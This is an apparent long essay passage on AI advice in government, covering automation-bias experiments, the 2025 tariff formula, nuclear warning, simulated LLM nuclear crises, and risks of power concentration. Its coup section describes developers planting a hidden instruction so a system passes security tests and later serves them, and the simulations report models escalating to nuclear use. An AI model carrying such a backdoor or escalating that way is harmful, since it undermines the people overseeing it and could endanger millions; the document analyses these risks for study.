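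They also worry about tools that let a government bind itself to a future action. A promise to punish free-riders works better if nobody can withdraw it, but so does a blackmailer's threat. Two rivals could race to make the first irrevocable threat, and humanity could lock in a bad choice before learning that it was bad. An agreement that lasts for decades should therefore have review dates and a way to withdraw, even though this weakens the commitment. For the same reason, governments should be more willing to automate checks on whether countries comply with a treaty than punishments for breaking it.

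A mediator can steer a group without anyone noticing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises two critics of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with free deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the goal and the voting rule all contain value judgements, as the choice between statements A and B shows. *Agora* (2026) also notes concerns that AI summaries of public input could misrepresent people and give too much power to whoever interprets that input.

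The experiments support part of this criticism. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine weighted majority and minority opinions fairly in its first statements, but gave minorities too much weight after the round of criticism. Some negotiators might welcome this extra weight for minorities, but they should be able to choose whether to use it. The parties can limit the mediator's influence by agreeing on the voting rule beforehand, seeing the rejected drafts as well as the winner, and running the same opinions through a second system. They also need to know who owns the mediator. Even then, some will refuse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation.

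Weaker states may have the most to lose. If a large country can test thousands of versions of a clause overnight and a small island state has three delegates and a public chatbot, the text will probably favour the large country. The main obstacle for a small delegation may be a lack of trade data, lawyers who can check the AI's suggestions, and a system secure enough to hold its real negotiating limits. The price of the software may matter less, since AI forecasts already cost very little. A treaty secretariat could offer every delegation the same tools and independent staff to help use them, and give even the smallest delegation enough time to examine each new draft before the vote.

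## Deciding how far to trust machine advice

A government that uses AI to project the climate, forecast votes and draft treaty clauses still has to decide which answers to believe. As a safeguard, a person usually reviews the advice before anyone acts on it. How well this works depends on how people respond to machine advice. Researchers have tested this with army cadets, civil servants, teachers, doctors and paid volunteers.

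### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine has proved more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a deadly example of aversion, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the US warship *Vincennes* in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

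Automation bias takes two forms. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments test only the first form, because it is easier to measure. The second may be more dangerous for a climate office, because a learned model that understates warming gives staff no warning to question.

### What reviewers do in experiments

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

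In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Each group failed to switch to a correct AI answer in about 45% of trials, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion.

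That 45% may be too high. The team says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 1,560 trials with advice, whether or not the AI disagreed, and the paper reports 1,592. The count seems to include trials in which the AI and the participant agreed. If so, someone who started with the right answer and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

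The cadets' training may explain why they followed bad advice less often, but the study can't prove this because the groups differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The public also scored only 52% in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, compared with the cadets' 77%, although the gap in following bad advice remained after adjusting for practice scores. The most encouraging result is that the cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when testing was unfinished (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction.

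Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no evidence of automation bias in three Dutch experiments. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

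A study of 1,339 Greek teachers suggests the opposite. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed each teacher a pupil's exercise graded 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. In the harsh version, the grade was too low, because four answers were correct and the pupil deserved 8. In the lenient version, it was too high, because the pupil deserved less than 5. Half the teachers read that a colleague had set the grade, and half that an AI had.

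Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI than one from a colleague, which widened what the researchers call the fairness gap by 22%. Teachers corrected lenient grades from either source about equally often. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to object.

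In the largest of these experiments, people followed the AI too little. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could also search the web. They got 73.5% right, while copying the AI would have got 73.3% right.

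That near-tie reflects two opposite effects. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants still got 62% right, so they had or found information that it lacked. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers conclude that participants gave the AI's information roughly the right weight but were too confident in their own.

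They then tested several ways of dividing the work, using new participants.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, people without its help otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, people with its help otherwise | 74.9% |

In the experiment, which used the 2024 model GPT-4o, splitting the cases between people and the AI worked better than having people review everything. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, even the best division of work would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

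A climate ministry can't simply copy this design. The researchers knew how often the AI was right at each level of confidence because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers, but nobody has a comparable set of finished climate policies.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because each team counted different things as mistakes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, so someone who trusts both equally, even if too much, shows no automation bias. Kahn and colleagues counted how often people followed wrong advice. The fact-checking team measured how many correct answers people lost by ignoring a well-calibrated probability. The same person could show no bias on the first measure and still do badly on the other two.

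It probably also matters whether reviewers start from their own answer or a finished one. The cadets had already committed to an answer when they received the advice, so following it meant admitting a mistake. The teachers saw a finished grade, and changing it took effort. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fact-checkers saw the AI's probability before they answered and still relied too much on their own information. But the fact-checkers earned money for accuracy and could look things up, while the teachers' only reward was a €0.50 charity donation for completing the survey.

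Knowing a subject well doesn't reliably help people judge how far to trust machine advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Two opinions based on the same blurred scan provide less information than two based on different evidence, so a radiologist who counts both in full will be too sure.

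Being comfortable with AI doesn't reliably protect people from following bad advice either. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed less bad advice, but among the Greek teachers, those who were confident with technology deferred most. In Kahn's data, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that its keenest AI users will make the best reviewers.

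### What a reviewer lets through

Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If a human reviewer checks every one but catches only a fifth of the errors, 40 still get through, and the error rate falls only from 5% to 4%.

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer never rejects correct advice. The table allows for such rejections and assumes that whatever replaces the correct advice is wrong.

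| Reviewer | Wrong advice let through | Right advice overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches a fifth of errors | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Catches a fifth, overturns 4% of right advice | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Catches four-fifths, overturns 4% of right advice | 10 | 38 | 48 |

When 950 recommendations are correct, overruling even a small share of them causes many errors. A reviewer who catches 10 mistakes does more good than harm only by overturning fewer than 10 of the 950, or about 1%. This changes if some errors do more harm than others. An office might accept 38 needlessly cautious decisions to stop one recommendation that would start a war.

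A machine's advice becomes harder to review well as the machine gets more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an improved system makes only 10 errors in 1,000 and the reviewer, used to good advice, catches one of them. Nine errors get through instead of 40, so the office is better off. But the reviewer now contributes almost nothing, and an office that still counts on the review may let the system make riskier decisions.

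### When no outcome arrives

People can learn how far to trust an adviser by seeing how the advice turns out. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and spent about 47 seconds on each. It takes roughly 100 outcomes to distinguish an adviser who is wrong 5% of the time from one who is wrong 10% of the time, and the fact-checkers could have collected that many in about 80 minutes. A ministry that makes four major climate decisions a year needs 25 years to make 100, and then has to wait for the results. By then the AI system, the ministers and most of the staff will have changed several times.

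Even when the results of a decision are known, they may be hard to interpret. If a ministry rejects a recommendation to build higher sea walls and no flood comes for 20 years, the advice may have been wrong, or the ministry may have been lucky. The system's record on short-range forecasts is little help in judging its advice on sea walls.

Seeing outcomes doesn't always correct people's trust in machine advice. The health-technology site DHInsights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors failed to notice an AI's errors in classifying patients. In one experiment, the doctors judged a treatment effective even after seeing evidence that patients recovered just as often without it. They did no better than non-specialists had in an earlier study.

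The Dutch case suggests that a public scandal can make officials more careful. But the victims of the benefits scandal were identifiable and could complain, while the people most harmed by a poor climate decision may not be born for decades.

### The tariff formula

In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs on most of its trading partners. They included very high rates for some extremely poor countries, such as 50% for Lesotho. Observers soon worked out the rule behind the numbers:

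tariff = ½ × (imports − exports) / imports

with a minimum of 10%. If the United States buys $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $40 billion, the gap is 60% of imports and the tariff is 30%. The Office of the US Trade Representative published a longer version with two further terms, one for how strongly buyers respond to prices and one for how much of a tariff reaches import prices. It set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so cancel out.

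People then found that several chatbots proposed much the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors the use of algorithms. AlgorithmWatch calls the case an extreme and "admittedly unprovable" example of chatbots influencing a government.

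The formulas match, but nobody has published a draft, a chat log or a witness's account showing that an official got the formula from a chatbot. The ratio is also simple enough for someone to have thought of it without help, and a leading question can steer a chatbot towards it. To take invented figures, suppose officials who consulted a chatbot would have ended up with this formula 90% of the time, and officials who didn't would have chosen it 30% of the time. The match would then triple the odds that they used one, raising an initial probability of 10% to 25%. With any plausible figures, the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

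The evidence that the calculation was wrong is stronger than the evidence about where it came from. Brent Neiman, an economist whose research the trade office had cited, wrote that his results implied a value of about 0.95 instead of 0.25, which would have made the tariffs roughly a quarter as large. A reviewer could have found the discrepancy by reading the cited study, whether the formula came from a chatbot or an official.

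Governments keep few public records that would settle such questions. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, a freedom-of-information request revealed seven questions the technology secretary had asked ChatGPT, such as why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government refused broader requests as "vexatious".

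### Nuclear warning

Nuclear warning is an especially hard setting for judging machine advice. An officer may have only minutes to decide, warning systems have never had a real nuclear attack to detect, and trusting a false warning or dismissing a real one could kill millions of people.

In 1981 the Soviet Union started an intelligence programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise strike by the West. Officers abroad watched for signs such as lights on late in government ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Analysts in Moscow also used a computer model. According to a 1990 review by a US intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, the model used about 40,000 indicators to calculate Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet officials considered a figure of 60% safe, but by 1984 it had dropped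 to 45%.

Some of the evidence behind the Soviet fear was circular, even though the number looked precise. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had asked for signs of an attack, so his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. Historians disagree about how close this brought the two sides to war. The same thing could happen today if several officials put similar leading questions to the same chatbot. AlgorithmWatch warns that the matching answers could then be mistaken for a consensus.

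On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

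An invented calculation shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is

0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

Now suppose that 2% of real attacks would begin with only a handful of missiles, while half of all false alarms look like that. If an alarm shows only a handful, the probability that it is real falls to about 0.04%. During a severe crisis, the starting probability would be much higher, so the same alarm would be more credible.

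A rule that a person must decide would have allowed both Petrov's correct decision to reject the machine's warning and the *Vincennes* crew's mistaken decision to disregard their system's data. Unlike the crew, Petrov had a second source of information and a clear idea of what a real attack would look like.

The United States and China both endorsed human control of AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. An officer who has thirty seconds to decide and sees only the machine's display would satisfy such a rule but provide little protection.

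### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategist Kenneth Payne (2026) tested how three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, would behave as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that such models already advise human strategists.

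He ran 21 games, each lasting up to 40 turns. On every turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, and three games ended in full nuclear war. No model chose to give way. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% to signalling, which has caused some confusion, but Payne's paper gives that figure for the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

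Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other two models, but when it faced one, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. An adviser that looks cautious when tested without a deadline could therefore recommend something drastic when an official sets one.

The 95% figure overstates how often the models chose nuclear strikes. The games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 moves across both sides. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would contain at least one. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reports that no model chose such strikes in more than 11% of its actions.

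The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The simulation added random accidents, which could only make an action more extreme. There were 46 of them in 21 games, according to the critique. They caused two of the three full nuclear wars by raising GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum.

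In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar crisis in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The two sides found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They played each version only a few times and can't say whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running one model a few hundred times to find out.

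Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that the training texts are the cause, because writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. They point out that such games show how language models behave, not how human leaders would.

Payne partly answers the objection about design by pointing out that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening strategic strikes. Both the model and the rules seem to matter. The experiment is good evidence that an AI adviser's recommendations can change with the model, the stated goal and the deadline, though it is a poor guide to how likely such an adviser is to recommend a nuclear strike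 in a real crisis.

### A procedure for checking advice

The steps below give a reviewer better options than approving or rejecting a finished recommendation. They address the mistakes described above, though the evidence for some steps is indirect.

1. **Write down your own estimate first.** The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. Recording an estimate beforehand makes it harder to skip the work. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs that forced people to think, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least. The risk is that reviewers will cling to their own number, since overconfidence was the fact-checkers' main problem. The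 office should settle in advance how to combine the two. If the reviewer says 20%, the system says 60% and their records are similar, they could start from 40% and require a written reason for moving away from it.

2. **Consult a system that is independent.** If two systems are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only two or three recommendations in 1,000. If they rely on the same model or data, the number could be as high as 50. Petrov's radar was useful because it did not depend on the satellites. Before treating agreement as confirmation, the reviewer should find out what the two systems share, including their suppliers. The radiologists' double counting shows that people don't make this adjustment unprompted.

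3. **Ask for reasons, and check them.** Explanations can backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs get users to verify the advice independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Someone should trace at least the most important number to its source, as a reader of Neiman's research could have done with the 0.25. The reviewer should also repeat the question with irrelevant details changed. In one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests, naming a politician from a different German party as the recipient reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, although the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. This did not happen every time. After Payne's results, it also seems sensible to ask once with the deadline and once without it.

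4. **Keep a record of every override.** For each recommendation, the office should store the prompt, the system's version, the reviewer's first estimate, the final decision and the reason for any difference. When outcomes arrive, it can count how often people followed right advice, followed wrong advice, rejected right advice and rejected wrong advice. None of the experiments here tests whether keeping such a record improves decisions. The argument for it is that the office otherwise can't tell whether its reviewers are too trusting or too suspicious, and outsiders can't settle a dispute like the one over the tariffs. For slow decisions, the record should also name early signs to check, such as what a sea wall has cost after two years.

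5. **Plant errors.** A separate team inserts recommendations that it knows to be wrong and sees how many the reviewers catch. The Greek study was in effect a test of this kind, and it revealed a weakness that teachers might never have noticed in their own grading. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives another reason, since reviewers who meet an occasional error have less cause to stop looking. This is also the only step that gives people working on slow decisions quick feedback about their own checking.

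An office can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the team plants 50 errors and the reviewers find 10 of them, along with 10 real errors. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the reviewers catch about a fifth of each, so there were about 50 real errors and about 40 remain. The estimate is rough because, with 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. It will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so the team should copy mistakes the system has actually made.

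The team must list everything it plants and remove all of it before anyone acts on the advice. It should never run such a test on a live warning system. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the US missile-warning network, and for several minutes screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

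## Who controls the systems and the decisions

An office can check machine advice carefully and still have little control over it. Somebody else may own the system, choose what it optimises and decide who may use it.

### Four points where advice becomes power

A hypothetical Coastal Fund, paid for by thirty countries, spends $10 billion a year to protect their coasts. One company's AI model ranks the projects that members propose. Under the fund's rules the ranking is only advice, and a board of ministers decides.

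Somebody first has to set the objective. Two of the proposed projects cost $100 million each:

| Project | Damage avoided | People protected |
|---|---|---|
| Sea wall for a port | $900 million | 20,000 |
| Raised houses in a river delta | $150 million | 400,000 |

The port scores six times as high as the delta if the model ranks projects by damage avoided, but the delta scores twenty times as high as the port if it ranks them by people protected. Whoever chooses the measure therefore largely decides which project is picked, and that person may be an engineer at the company who used property values because the data were easy to get.

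It also matters who sees the results first. Suppose the company and the fund's permanent staff get the ranking three weeks before the ministers. An insider could then buy land behind the planned sea wall. The staff could also rerun the model with small changes until a favoured country moved up, and show the ministers only the last version.

A delta country that lost out cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the reason was its flood risk or its low house prices. To check this itself rather than ask the company, it needs the data, the weights and the right to rerun the model with another objective.

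Finally, somebody must be able to refuse. The ministers can vote down any project, but if the fund let its own analysts go when it bought the model, the ministers have no alternative to propose, and approving the list is easiest. The company can refuse the fund much more easily, by ending the contract or withdrawing the model, and so can the government of the country where the company is based.

### A coup that needs few people

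One way to lose control is through a deliberate seizure of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, even an established democracy.

The argument that AI could make coups easier starts from the number of people a coup has always needed. Soldiers have to move, officials obey and technicians keep the networks running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or giving a warning. The chance that all 50 go along is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is about 77%.

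Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to get there:

1. A head of government or a general replaces human staff with AI systems built to obey that leader alone.
2. Developers hide an instruction in a system before a government buys it. The system passes its security tests, and later acts for the people who planted the instruction.
3. A few insiders have sole use of far better tools for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

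*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates the third route with an imagined company executive who shares unrestricted use of an unreleased model with a few trusted researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that outsiders could hack automated armed forces and take control of them, so foreign enemies might be the plotters, as well as company staff or sitting leaders.

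Nobody has staged such a coup, so the argument is an untested inference from ordinary ones. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research which found that coups depend heavily on coordination and expectations. Military units are more likely to comply with a side that appears to be in control. A group that controlled what officers saw on their screens might therefore need the support of fewer officers.

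The first route looks the most distant, because it needs machines that can do the work of most soldiers and police. The third needs only unequal access, which already exists because developers have their strongest models before anyone else does. A coup is unlikely to start with a coastal fund, but the risk grows if the same government buys the same company's model for disaster response, policing and the army, because one hidden instruction could then reach all three.

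### Institutions that stop depending on people

People could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it or any AI acting against its makers' intentions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because people visibly press them to, by voting, protesting and suing, and partly because states need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run government offices. The second reason may be the stronger.

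A government has less reason to concede to a general strike if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. If taxes on people's work and spending supply $80 of every $100 it raises, a strike that halves this income costs it $40. If AI companies supply the $80 and people only $20, the same strike costs it $10. Automated police would weaken citizens' position further, since human officers sometimes refuse orders and are reluctant to harm the communities they come from. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, ordinary people may find them too complicated to use.

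Each step would look sensible when a government took it. A ministry automates because software is cheaper and more consistent than staff, and because rival countries are doing the same. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems what to propose and how to write it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to influence events at all, or even to meet their basic needs, which would be an existential catastrophe. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

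Their main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports the claim that states become less responsive as they depend less on their citizens, but it is weaker evidence for how far that would go. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Oil states also still need people to guard the wells and staff the ministries, so none of them shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. That objection has become somewhat weaker in a year of very fast progress, although a government can still choose to automate slowly.

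Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, connects this loss of influence to short-sighted policy. AI systems that select information for attention push visible crises ahead of slow dangers. Institutions then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and delegate more decisions to AI because people seem too slow. The people who could have challenged the AI leave or get out of practice. Sahoo models the last step like this:

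next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if unused)

Capacity means people's ability to contest the AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions the institution delegates. If the Coastal Fund delegates half its decisions and its analysts' skills go unused, it loses 13% of its capacity a year, or half in five years. In Sahoo's main simulation, recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years.

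The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise, and the gloomy result follows partly from that assumption. A fund that added 15% a year through training would cancel the loss. Sahoo's historical check is also doubtful. It reports that US spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86% to 52% of total federal spending. The percentages can't be right as stated, since the federal government spent trillions of dollars in both years. The mechanism is plausible for climate policy, where a flood gets more attention than a sea wall that prevented one, but the simulation does not show how fast it works.

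### One mistake in forty capitals

A third problem is that many governments may rely on the same few models and make the same mistake, even if nobody loses power.

Suppose 40 governments each depend on AI to notice a new danger, and every model has a 5% chance of missing it. On average two governments miss it, however they share the models out. The extremes are very different:

| Arrangement | At least one government misses it | All 40 miss it |
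|---|---|---|
| 40 independent models | 87% | practically never |
| 4 independent models, 10 governments each | 19% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 shared model | 5% | 5% |

Whether it is safer for governments to take different approaches or follow a single standard depends on the danger. Variety is much safer when one alert government can warn the others, as with a new disease or an error in a climate projection. But a single good standard is safer when one careless government is enough to cause the disaster, for example by allowing the release of an engineered virus.

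The middle row is too optimistic, because models from different companies share many errors. All 24 language models that Lee and colleagues tested on a simulated city overestimated rare events. Most of the learned climate models in the AIMIP comparison understated recent warming, and several chatbots proposed much the same crude tariff formula. The chance that four real models all miss a danger is therefore between 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 20, but nobody knows where in that range. Governments don't have many more models to choose from. According to one American think tank, three US developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) clearly lead in the most advanced models.

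### What the numbers leave out

The port ranked above the delta because the model counted property. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, argue that this problem is general. AI works on machine-readable data, so its results favour what people have already counted. A farming system that maximises yields and carbon savings may displace traditional farming methods that also protect the wider ecosystem, because those benefits are hard to quantify and politically easy to dismiss.

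Machen and Pearce also object to the idea of an optimal policy. The weights that rank one consideration above another are political choices, and few people can see them inside a machine-learning model. The system may have narrowed the options before anyone debates them. Integrated assessment models already influence decisions about which places to protect and which to abandon. Machen and Pearce cite research finding that Louisiana's coastal plan addressed flooding unevenly along lines of race and vulnerability. A model trained on such decisions could repeat the pattern.

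This criticism is strongest where a system returns one answer, and weaker against methods such as the JUSTICE model, which produced 22 policies and left the choice open. Numbers do harm when some are shown and others are left out, but they can also expose a political choice that would otherwise stay hidden. A minister who privately prefers the port would find that choice harder to defend if a table showed that the delta has twenty times as many people.

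Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, argue that calculations about extinction give an illusion of neutrality. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, and 100 trillion people could live in the future. The expected gain is 100 million lives, so the programme beats almost anything a government could do for people now, even though both inputs are guesses. An expert body set up to protect the long-term future would never have to yield to voters who want a hospital if it reasoned this way. Müller and Spielkamp also think such methods neglect slower routes to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against real threats. They acknowledge that this would need empirical research.

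Their criticism applies to fewer decisions than it seems to, because many precautions are worthwhile even without counting future people. The earlier safeguard calculation, with its threshold of 0.1%, counted only the damage from the catastrophe itself. Expert bodies can also advise without making the final decision. Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends emissions limits for five-year periods, about 12 years before each one begins. Ministers then propose the limits, Parliament approves them, and a government that departs from the advice has to publish its reasons. An AI system could be part of such an arrangement. The danger is greater when the body's advice takes effect automatically, or when nobody outside the body can reproduce the calculation.

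### Washington and the top models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. The order ruled out a licensing requirement and gave nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

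Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company responded by switching the models off for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

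OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). News came on 8 July that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

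The framework was ready by August, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. In September the administration reached an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for the documents. The administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

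The Coastal Fund's four questions have fairly clear answers here. A security official sets the threshold. The government and partners it helps to choose see the models first. The public cannot check the tests or the rules. Companies may refuse to take part, but since June they have Anthropic's experience to consider when deciding.

Critics on the left and right say the programme amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress, on the left, points out that a government could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto preapproval regime.

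The order's legal basis is weak. Just Security notes that the order cites no law that would allow mandatory licensing. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export-control law is a strained fit, partly because in 2025 the administration cancelled the rule that would have created a control category for AI models.

It is less clear whether the government was wrong to act. Mythos had unusual hacking abilities, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this case arbitrary and suggests that the real motive was a feud with Anthropic. The evidence is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the restriction was justified or vindictive, which is a serious problem even if the officials were right.

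Users abroad can lose access to a model because of a decision that neither they nor the company made. The Coastal Fund, for example, would have lost its model for nearly three weeks if it had relied on Fable 5.

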